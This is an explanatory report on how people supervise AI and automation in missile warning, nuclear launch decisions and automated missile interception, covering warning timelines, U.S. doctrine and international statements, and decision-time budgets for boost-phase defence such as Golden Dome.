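# Human supervision of AI in missile warning and rapid defensive response

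## How missile warning and fast defence work, and where people sit in them

Early warning means detecting a missile launch or attack soon enough to respond before impact. Work on the first large American missile-warning radars began in 1957, according to *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists (Hays, 2026). Satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor followed. A warning can lead to interception, which destroys an incoming missile, drone or aircraft, or to retaliation, which means launching one's own weapons in answer to an attack or a report of one. Computers already do much of the detecting and sorting, and armed forces are now considering software that learns from data for the same work. A common response to concerns about this is to require that people stay in control. How much this requirement can achieve depends a good deal on where the person sits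 in the chain and how many minutes remain when the report reaches them.

The American system is the best documented publicly. Missile warning is one part of its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning, make decisions and send orders. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites an estimate that NC3 includes more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

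### One launch, minute by minute

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the sequence of U.S. decisions during a Russian attack with land-based missiles. Blair had been a missile launch officer and later worked on nuclear disarmament, so his schedule is an informed outsider's, not an official one.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the rocket's plume and sends the data to the warning centres |
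| 4 | Warning crews report their confidence in a threat to North America: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and crews confirm the attack |
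| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves their identity with codes; the Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | The first incoming warheads detonate |

The satellite step works only while the motor burns, which for these missiles is four to seven minutes. According to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Force directive, a squadron at Buckley in Colorado runs the main ground station, where crews process the infrared data, check it and pass it on. Hart and Goldwater explained to the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the system's basic method is to match each heat signature against those from earlier missile launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the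 ground can give off similar heat.

The data then goes to the missile warning centres and to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. In an older account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD's command director calls the sensor sites directly to ask whether the launch is valid, while the Pentagon's command centre opens a conference call.

That call is the first of a series. Hart and Goldwater described three levels:

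- A missile display conference links the duty officers at the command posts. It is routine (there were more than 1,500 in 1979), and it ends when NORAD's commander judges whether the data show a threat.
- A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It can order early steps to protect the forces, for example readying an airborne command post for take-off.
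- A missile attack conference brings in the president. As of October 1980 nobody had ever convened one.

Hays describes a similar sequence of conferences in use today, the last of which is for sending the order. On Blair's schedule, officers have about five minutes after the first report to reach the president.

Radar is the second check. Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two sensor types that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. A fault or trick of the light that causes a false infrared detection should not also produce a radar echo. Space Operations Command says that satellite outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". In Blair's table, however, officers notify the president and the head of Strategic Command sets out the options before the radars have detected anything. Hays also thinks satellite data alone might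 be enough to wake the president.

The president makes the final decision and does not need anyone else to agree. Blair says that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks them to speak.

### How much time the leader has

Decision time is what remains of the available time after subtracting the time needed for detection, assessment and execution. Estimates vary. Blair's table gives seven minutes, though two years earlier he had estimated at most ten (The Japan Times, 2017). Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, an online timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, estimates two to three minutes at best.

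All of these estimates assume a flight of about thirty minutes, so they must differ in how much time they give the other steps. Blair's figures suggest one explanation. In his timeline, the president starts deliberating at minute 10, when the radars first detect the missiles, but the radar work continues until minute 15. A president who waited for it to finish would have two minutes left, which is close to Lewis's number. If this is right, the longer estimates include several minutes in which the radars are still reporting.

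Speeding up the launch itself would save little time. The launch sequence for the Minuteman II, an older land-based missile, took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, quotes a 1975 report by the RAND research institute that puts a Minuteman at high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Blair's figure of five to ten minutes from order to launch is similar. Any large time saving therefore has to come from detection and assessment. According to the National Security Archive, the first warning radars gave commanders only fifteen minutes' notice, and infrared satellites improved on that from the early 1970s. Hays hopes that well-designed AI could now give commanders more time by making the warning data clearer sooner.

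Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack, but only minutes for a submarine-launched or regional one. Hart and Goldwater pointed out that submarine-launched missiles could also destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the whole warning system might work for only a short time.

The physicist Postol (2022) estimates that Russian leaders would get about seven to eight minutes of radar warning of a submarine-launched missile, a quarter to a third of what American leaders have. In Blair's timeline for the United States, the president's briefing starts eight minutes after a satellite detects the launch. If Russia's process is about as slow, the warheads would arrive at about the time the briefing began.

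### Who decides that a report is real

The most detailed public source on this is Strategic Command's instruction 534-16, from September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director published a commentary, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). He warns that Strategic Command may have since replaced the instruction, though he thinks the basic design still holds.

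Responsibility for assessing an attack depends mainly on where it occurs. NORAD's commander assesses only attacks on North America. Regional commanders report on attacks against American forces and allies in their own areas. The head of Strategic Command assesses attacks on US spacecraft and takes over for any of the other commanders who cannot do the job.

The instruction contains two standards of proof. The standard for strategic warning, meaning warning of an attack that might prompt a nuclear response, leaves "little room for error" and requires unambiguous information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, quotes the same word, "unambiguous", from official doctrine. Hayes doubts that anyone can meet the standard, since information in a crisis is usually degraded, and he thinks a system that assumes otherwise may mislead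 the people who rely on it.

Theatre warning covers missiles aimed at forces or allies within a region. Because these missiles arrive so quickly, regional commanders adopted a policy called "assured" warning. The name is slightly misleading, because crews prioritise reporting as fast as possible, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports".

A crew that detects a regional launch opens a voice conference at once. The forces at risk hear the report at the same time as the warning centre that verifies it. The centre then asks the other crews what they have detected, works out what is true, and gives everyone a summary. If the first report was wrong, the crew cancels it. People therefore check the warning after it has gone out, which is tolerable when the immediate result of a false alarm is that soldiers take shelter unnecessarily.

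The one check before a warning message is released is that, in peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to send it, such as pressing the release button twice. This guards against a slip of the hand but doesn't provide a second opinion, because the same operator takes both actions. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action, so the safeguard can be weakest when operators are busiest. U.S. Strategic Command's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004) already included this rule.

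### False alarms, misses and the threshold between them

A false alarm is a report of an attack that isn't happening, and a missed detection is a failure to report a real one. Strategic Command has its own labels for these errors in theatre warning. A crew commits a "false report" if it releases a report of something that never happened, and a "mission failure" if it fails to release a report of a real event. Operators can easily infer from these labels that their superiors consider a mission failure the worse mistake.

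With the same sensor and data, adjusting a detector to miss fewer launches also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose it reports a launch whenever infrared brightness passes a set level. If engineers lower that level, the detector catches dimmer rocket motors but also mistakes more solar glare for launches. Raising it filters out glare but also some missiles. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between the two errors "a continuing problem" in 1980. Strategic Command's 2011 instruction treats the setting as adjustable and states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

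Better evidence can reduce both errors. Two satellites that view the same plume from different angles can fix its position in three dimensions, and a radar track adds an independent source. But waiting for radar to confirm a satellite report takes at least nine minutes on Blair's timeline. If both sensors must agree, any gap in radar coverage could also lead to a missed attack, and Hays notes that the closure of south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia left the United States more exposed from that direction. Some weapons may escape both sensors. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles from submarines near the American coast to go undetected for their entire flight.

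### Why interception and retaliation may need different rules

Arguments about human control often distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the system can take it, and a human "on the loop", who watches the system act by itself and can stop it.

The American position is to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. Hays quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told the Senate in 2025 that this would hold for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. Satellites and ground software detect a missile's plume and process the data before anyone looks at it, so the promise about "informing" presumably requires a person to pass on the report but not to make the detection.

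A person can also be in the loop for one action and out of it for the next. The theatre operator who presses the release button approves a message, but that approval does not cover what a missile battery does with it.

| | Interception | Nuclear retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes or less against a regional missile; part of half an hour against an intercontinental one | About half an hour at best, of which the leader gets perhaps two to ten minutes |
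| Cost of a false alarm | Wasted interceptors; at worst, a friendly or civilian aircraft shot down | A nuclear attack on a country that had not attacked, with no way to recall the missiles |
| Cost of a miss | The weapon reaches its target | Possible loss of land-based missiles and command posts; surviving submarines can still respond |
| Effect of waiting for approval | May use up the only chance to hit | May prevent an irreversible mistake |

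The bottom row shows why one rule may not suit both air defence and nuclear retaliation. An air-defence crew that waits for certainty can lose the engagement, leaving the people under the missile unprotected. Launch on warning means launching nuclear forces after sensors report an attack and before its warheads land. It has a similar deadline, but only for weapons that the attack could destroy. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start firing at minutes 35 to 40, after the first warheads have landed, and bombers release their weapons 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. A president who lets the deadline pass loses some options but keeps others, as long as orders can still get through.

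The contrast has limits, because the time available depends on the range of the incoming weapon as much as on the response. Defence against intercontinental missiles may leave time for a human decision that defence against short-range rockets does not. A mistaken interception could also have far worse consequences than a wasted interceptor if it destroyed another state's aircraft during a crisis.

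The two responses also share equipment. The upgraded warning radars search for attacks on North America and supply tracks to missile-defence forces. The same infrared satellites feed both theatre and strategic warning. Hayes fears that a mistake in a regional conflict could now reach the national level within minutes. He infers this from the architecture and cites no case of it happening. Still, Strategic Command's instruction lists mislabelling a missile's type among the errors crews should expect, and explains that this matters because the label "prompts certain actions at the operational and strategic levels".

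## The view that AI may inform but a person must decide

The United States, Britain, France and China have all stated that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States also openly welcomes AI in much of the work that comes before that decision, including early warning. The statements on human control cover retaliation and other nuclear use, but not interception.

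Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department and later on AI policy at the White House, thinks AI has to be present throughout NC3 and expects large benefits in warning and detection. He wants to reserve the decision to use the weapons for the president. He discusses this in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with Pranay Vaddi, a former senior arms control official on the National Security Council. People sometimes take the American position to mean that AI has no place in NC3, a reading McGuire calls "profoundly wrong".

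### The case for it

Vaddi's main argument is that using nuclear weapons is a political decision. The host objected that driverless cars already drive better than most people, so AI will probably do much of this work better too within five or ten years. Vaddi largely accepted this for intelligence work but not for the decision itself. Even if advisers tell a president that destroying certain targets will force a surrender, the president still has to judge whether the other country would fight on, and what the consequences would be at home and abroad. If calculation were enough, Vaddi says, governments could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago, without AI.

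This argument doesn't depend on AI performing badly, so better models don't weaken it much. But it only supports having a person make the decision. Whether a satellite has detected a rocket motor is a question of fact, and for that question it matters a great deal whether people or software make fewer mistakes.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and McGuire also thinks leaving the initial decision to the president has little downside for the United States beyond "a very stressful few minutes". The country has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders, so he sees little to gain from automating the order.

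The argument from context also applies to the warning process. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) distinguishes between detecting a launch and judging whether it is a threat. The judgement requires political and military knowledge that an AI system may lack. An officer who knows that relations are calm, or that a neighbour has announced a space launch, has a reason beyond the sensor data to doubt an alarm. The usual example is the Soviet officer who disbelieved a satellite warning in 1983. Context can also mislead, because knowing that a severe crisis is under way would make a false alarm more believable.

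Agahi expects AI to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can. It could also improve the existing method of matching a suspected launch against earlier heat signatures. She also suggests that AI could spot faulty sensors from unusual readings. This use may be more valuable, because technical failures caused several past false alarms.

Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. Vaddi says that even a few minutes "matter a lot" when a president is choosing between attacking now and riding out the attack. On Blair's timeline, software might shorten the crews' first assessment and the radar confirmation, which together take about eight minutes. It can't make a ground radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon, and it doesn't obviously help officers reach the president by phone. So it would probably save a few minutes at most, but Blair's timeline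 leaves the president only seven to deliberate.

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, argues that AI should create time for accurate decisions and not rush them. He attaches conditions:

- Decision-makers should always be able to check AI conclusions against independent sources.
- The warning system should still work if the AI fails.
- It may be prudent to use several algorithms trained on different data, so that one bad dataset doesn't mislead them all.

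Support for AI in an advisory role predates the current models. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Hruby and Miller (2021) judged that AI for communications and decision support was relatively low-risk and likely to be stabilising, while automated retaliatory launch was "highly risky and should be avoided". Their summary lists early warning as a possible use but doesn't include it among those judged low-risk.

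### What the official texts cover

According to McGuire, a national commission on AI recommended in 2021 that the US government restrict AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. When he proposed a similar statement at the White House that year, defence officials found the idea strange. He told ChinaTalk that the American commitment slipped into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public statement of nuclear policy, almost because those officials had bigger things to worry about.

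Several other texts followed, and they differ in whether their promises can apply to warning software. A promise that covers only the decision to use weapons does not apply to it, but one that covers the actions informing that decision can.

| Text | Key words | Does it reach warning software? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions" | Yes, where the software's action is "critical" |
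| US, British and French statement, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, with the same limit |
| US and Chinese statements, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence authorization act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No, though Congress urges care |
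| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | Probably, since warning is usually counted as part of NC3 |

The posture review makes the strongest promise about warning, but its meaning depends heavily on the word "critical". Suppose software examines hundreds of heat sources and discards most of them before an operator looks. If it discards a real missile, no person has approved that step, yet the step seems clearly critical to informing the president. But a strict reading would rule out equipment that the United States has used for decades. On the looser reading, a person only has to pass on the report. The promise then protects against false alarms much better than against missed detections, because an operator can't review a report that the software never produced.

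The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the British and French wording, which addresses the same subject in looser terms. "Control and involvement" could arguably also describe a human on the loop.

In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China made a statement that Vaddi calls "much simpler" and "less expansive" than the American policy. He wouldn't call it an agreement, but he counts it as a success that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. Either country could let a machine-learning detector report an attack directly to its leader and still keep to the statement, provided that the leader then made the decision.

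Section 1638 is the American statute on the subject. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an unofficial copy of the text, has two parts. The first is a "sense of Congress", an expression of opinion in which Congress welcomes the considered use of AI to "strengthen the security of" strategic communications and early warning networks, and asks for particular care that AI doesn't make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. The second is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Congress names the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of positive human action. This list covers the weapons and the orders sent to them, but not the incoming warning data.

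Read literally, the NDAA section welcomes more secure warning networks, not better detection. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, reads it more broadly. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the policy allows AI in early warning capabilities while people keep final authority. Nothing in the section contradicts this reading. The section also sets no test that a warning system must pass, requires no report to Congress and imposes no penalty.

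The section may require more human involvement in carrying out orders than the other texts do. Vaddi thinks that "positive human actions in execution" implies more than one person's approval, so if a president delegated a decision to a regional commander, the commander would also have to act personally. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes the provision as a policy that Biden and Xi had also agreed on in Lima. The provision only partly overlaps with their agreement, which concerned the decision rather than its execution.

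### What American officers think AI may do

Officers have described fairly broad uses for AI. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command says AI should choose the fastest and most secure route for a message from the decision-maker to the forces that would fire. He doesn't think a human operator could work this out with signals travelling in so many directions. Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggests using AI to predict maintenance problems and track adversaries' activities. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara told the same audience that the president will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

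Neuman also argued for keeping a human in the loop because an AI system is only as good as its data, which may be corrupt. He wants the person to make sure the data are right. That role informs the decision, so it fits the 2022 wording well. But a person looking at the same corrupt data may be no more able than the software to notice the problem. The check works if the person has a separate source to compare the data with, so Higgins's condition about independent sources seems important.

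General Cotton gave the clearest example of how AI could save time. In November 2024 he said that if a president asked how to carry out an instruction, he would much rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. His example makes more sense for a slower crisis in which the president wants something that isn't in the existing plans, since a missile attack already under way would never leave him a couple of hours. AI could be very useful in a slower crisis without adding to the time available after an attack warning.

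Vaddi can also imagine AI recommending options, for example by pointing out that other weapons have already destroyed a target. None of the national texts rules this out, as long as the human approvals promised in those texts remain in place.

Both former officials expect the rule to become less clear after nuclear use begins. McGuire, whose confidence in the rule applies to the initial decision, told ChinaTalk that "all bets are off" after that use begins, and that AI might be making many decisions, potentially including some to use nuclear weapons. His expectation is hard to reconcile with the posture review's sentence, which begins "In all cases" and covers both starting and ending nuclear use. Vaddi describes a possible future, perhaps thirty years away, in which the president approves one overall option and autonomous systems then strike targets without separate approval. He stresses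 that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now.

### How far integration has gone

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, think that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now (War on the Rocks, 2026). Some work continues, such as cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications, but the department is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

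The head of Strategic Command has made it sound more advanced. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quotes him in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to analyse and interpret large streams of data. The two accounts may be compatible. Strategic Command does a lot of planning and intelligence work, and AI could be integral to that while playing little part in assessing a missile attack. It isn't clear from public statements which tasks the commander had in mind.

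Missile warning technology is changing, however. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. She also mentions machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks.

Whether this gives leaders more time depends partly on their opponents. Admiral Richard Correll, who leads Strategic Command, warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use frontier AI to support targeting "in ways that compress decision timelines", according to Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, Stratcom chief says* (2026). Kimball worries about the same pressure on the American side, arguing that faster information processing allows a higher tempo of operations and that the speed may undermine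 human oversight of decisions and the plans behind them. None of the official texts requires that the time AI saves be given to leaders.

### Where governments stand now

The Trump administration has kept the human-in-the-loop position, at least for the final decision. Vaddi says a Pentagon spokesperson recently confirmed that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that no policy change was under consideration. Vaddi's paraphrase does not mention the actions that inform the decision. That omission is weak evidence of a change, because it may not reflect the spokesperson's exact words and Cotton repeated the full 2022 wording to the Senate in 2025.

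The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) predicts that the new Nuclear Strategy Review, now under way, will put more emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes. This could make Vaddi's reading of section 1638 more important, because he thinks larger regional nuclear forces would require more decisions close to the battlefield. It would then matter which commanders must approve an action and what information software has given them.

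Later defence acts have added little on AI in nuclear command. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) reports that the fiscal 2026 act has a subtitle on AI, but FAS's survey of the act's nuclear provisions, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, lists none on AI in NC3. The House passed its version of the 2027 bill in July 2026, while the Senate was still deadlocked over starting debate. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a provision for a department-wide programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. If that provision became law and applied to classified warning systems, it could do more to expose errors in warning software than section 1638 does.

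The General Assembly adopted the resolution Mexico proposed on AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put this into practice and affirm that the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

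The United States, Britain and France voted against it, though they had already promised human control. Russia also opposed it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state voted against it or abstained, and links this to concerns about regulating their use of nuclear weapons.

The Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's objection that the text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. Klare considers the American vote on nuclear command consistent with that outlook. If so, the United States objected to international rules, not to human control itself.

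Russia's position is harder to establish. It voted against both resolutions and isn't among the four countries whose commitments to human control the UN General Assembly noted. McGuire says Russia is the only country with an automated nuclear decision system, a reference to the Soviet-era system called Perimeter or Dead Hand. He thinks Russia wants such a system because it trusts its people less to carry out an order and worries about losing its leaders in a first strike. This is a former American official's interpretation of a rival, but it suggests why his argument from cost may be less persuasive in Moscow than in Washington.

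The 2025 resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026. That October, India told the First Committee, which handles disarmament, that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to The Tribune's *Universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable*. Like the US–Chinese statement, India's covers only that decision.

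At a UN conference in December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The Associated Press reports in *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (95.5 WSB, 2026) that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

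## The view that machines should intercept while people supervise

Governments' promises of human control leave out interception, which has been partly automatic for decades. Since about 1980, warships have carried guns that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, now wants AI and more autonomy in the defence of the whole country. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he calls an autonomous shot at an incoming missile low-risk, because it would happen in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you". He also asks who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers on a base sleep.

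### Why approval might cost more than it saves

The first argument for this view is that human approval takes time. A person needs a few seconds to notice the target, understand the display and press a button. If that takes five seconds, a crew could approve twelve shots a minute, which is enough for a single missile but far too few for thirty that arrive together.

Missiles also have nobody aboard, so a correct shot kills no one in the target. This removes much of the usual moral objection to autonomous weapons, which is that machines choose which people to kill.

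Another argument for this view rests on comparing the harms of two possible errors. Let *p* be the probability that an object is an incoming weapon, *M* the harm from letting a weapon through, and *W* the harm from shooting at something else. If the interceptor always hits, firing does less expected harm than holding fire whenever *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *M*). When a wrong shot only wastes an interceptor and letting a weapon through is a hundred times worse, the defence should fire at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a weapon. In that case, a person reviewing the shots would almost never have a good reason to stop one, and the review would use up time.

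The argument is strongest where nothing else in the sky resembles the target, and weaker where the object might be an airliner. If shooting down an airliner would be ten times worse than letting a missile through, the same formula raises the threshold to 91%. Mistaken identity is a real risk, since an Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

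The harm from failing to intercept a missile also varies. The American Physical Society (2025), the professional body of US physicists, cites an estimate that Israeli and American defences stopped 60% to 80% of the medium-range missiles in an attack on Israeli air bases. That counted as a success, but it would have been a catastrophe if one of the missiles that got through had carried a nuclear warhead to a city.

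### What the crew can stop in existing systems

The Pentagon sorts weapons into three levels of autonomy. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these levels to the more familiar "loop" terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so a human is in the loop. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself, with a human on the loop. A fully autonomous weapon needs no human action after someone activates it.

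The level often depends on a setting and not on the hardware. Most defensive systems can run at more than one level, and crews change the setting with the threat. Armed forces don't publish all the details, but the general arrangement is well known:

| System | What it defends | Main settings | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, a radar-guided gun | One ship, at a range of roughly 1.5 km | Automatic, or manual, in which the gun waits for a command to fire | The gun, by ordering it to hold fire, if there is time |
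| Aegis, a warship's radar and missile control system | The ship and others around it, at long range | From manual approval of each shot to automatic fire at any target that matches preset rules | Single shots in the manual settings; in the automatic ones, all firing or a particular rule |
| Patriot, a ground-based missile battery | A base, city or force | Semi-automatic, in which an operator approves each shot, or automatic, in which the battery fires unless an operator intervenes | A particular engagement, or all firing |
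| Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets | A town or similar area | The computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground; the crew normally approves launches, though automatic fire is reportedly possible | The launch of an interceptor |

On Phalanx, the operator has almost no time to use the veto, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1.5 km in five seconds. The operator mainly decides whether to switch the gun to automatic, and after that relies mostly on the engineers who wrote its rules.

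An Aegis crew has more time, but only a little more against a missile that skims the waves. A radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at a height of 5 metres until it is about 28 km away. The crew then has roughly 90 seconds if the missile travels at 300 metres a second, or 30 seconds at three times that speed. In the automatic setting, the crew has made most of its decisions beforehand by specifying the speed, height, direction and identity of the objects the ship may fire at.

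An Iron Dome operator can reject what the computer proposes but, as with warning reports, may never see what it has wrongly dismissed, such as a rocket it expects to land in a field. Having more time to decide would not remove this limit.

Some control can remain after launch. American air-defence crews distinguish between "cease fire", which stops new launches but lets missiles in flight continue, and "hold fire", which also requires crews to stop missiles in flight from hitting their targets if technically possible. A supervisor could therefore have some time to correct a mistake when an interceptor flies for a minute or more, but not after a gun fires.

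### The time budget for a missile whose motors are still burning

The hardest case for human approval is intercepting missiles from space during their boost phase, which the Trump administration wants to do. In January 2025 the president ordered a new missile shield, later named Golden Dome. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, quote the order's demand for "proliferated space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept". They oppose the idea, partly because they think it would be costly and easy for Russia and China to get around.

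*The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) gives about three minutes for the boost phase, when the rocket motors burn, followed by 20 to 30 minutes of coasting through space and about 30 seconds of re-entry. The coasting phase would leave time for a human decision, but by then the missile may have released decoys that look like the warhead to radar and infrared sensors. Hitting the missile during the boost phase avoids much of this problem, but everything then has to happen while the motors burn.

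For a boost-phase interception, the sum is:

*decision time = latest useful intercept − time when the defence can aim − interceptor's flight time*

Kleppner, Lamb and Mosher (2004), in *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, explain why the defence can't aim immediately. They assume that a modern infrared satellite first detects the rocket as a bright spot when it rises above the clouds, at about 7 km. A jet aircraft or a bright fire on the ground can look the same, so the satellite has to follow the spot until it is clearly moving sideways very fast. The defence doesn't know even roughly where to send an interceptor until then. The interceptor also has to hit before the rocket's motors have given the warhead enough speed to reach its target.

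The American Physical Society worked out these times for two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18. All times are in seconds after launch unless marked as a duration.

| | Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 45 | 30 |
| The defence can aim and fire | 65 | 45 |
| Latest useful intercept, for most of the lower 48 states | 285 | 165 |
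| Motors burn out | 289 | about 170 |
| **Duration left for decision and interceptor flight** | **220** | **120** |
| The same duration if the defence also has to protect Alaska | 195 | 100 |

Kleppner and colleagues summarise the same society's earlier study, which assumed a liquid-fuelled missile that burned for only 240 seconds, leaving 170 seconds for the decision and the interceptor's flight. North Korea's liquid-fuelled missile is slower and so easier to hit, but the country has since also fielded a solid-fuelled missile, which is harder to hit.

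How much of the 220 or 120 seconds a person can have depends on the distance to the nearest interceptor. If it needs 190 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15, 30 are left for a decision. If it needs all 220, none are. A government can therefore buy decision time by putting more interceptors in orbit, so that one is always closer. The American Physical Society estimated how many it would take:

| Attack | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
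|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The number of interceptors needed rises quickly because each one covers a circular area that shrinks with the square of its radius. Against the Hwasong-18, a 30-second pause uses a quarter of the available time. If an interceptor's reach also falls by a quarter, it covers about 56% of the original area. In practice the area shrinks further, because an interceptor spends its first seconds getting up to speed.

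The society puts the initial cost of the 5,500-interceptor system at $100 billion to $180 billion. At the same price per interceptor, allowing 30 seconds for a human decision would cost about $27 billion to $49 billion against ten Hwasong-15s and more than $350 billion against ten Hwasong-18s. These figures are rough and rest on optimistic assumptions, such as interceptors that never fail and an enemy that uses no countermeasures.

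The claim that there is no time for a human decision is too strong for slow-burning missiles but nearly right for fast-burning ones. It is strongest for interceptors on ships or drones near North Korea. A fast interceptor launched immediately from one very small area off the coast might reach a Hwasong-18 bound for Los Angeles, but no area would work if the launch were delayed by 30 seconds.

Thirty seconds is also much less time than people now take to assess a warning. On Blair's timeline, American crews first report their confidence in an attack four minutes after launch, more than a minute after a Hwasong-18 would have burned out. Any human decision in the boost phase would have to come from someone at a console with authority to fire, probably not the president.

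The American Physical Society says machine learning and improved sensors could give the defence more time by estimating the missile's path faster, though nobody has measured by how much. If a defence could aim ten seconds sooner, planners could give that time to a person or use it to cover more ground with the same interceptors. I expect the second choice to tempt them because it saves money.

Michael's example gives the United States 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. A missile from China would need about half an hour to reach the mainland, so he presumably means a single chance to intercept, or a launch from much closer. The example supports full automation only if the 90 seconds include the interceptor's flight. That would be shorter than any time in the American Physical Society's table. An interceptor with the performance that the society assumes would travel only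 about 280 km in 90 seconds, or 160 km if someone first took 30 seconds to decide. If the 90 seconds are for the decision alone, they are three times the longest decision time that the society considered.

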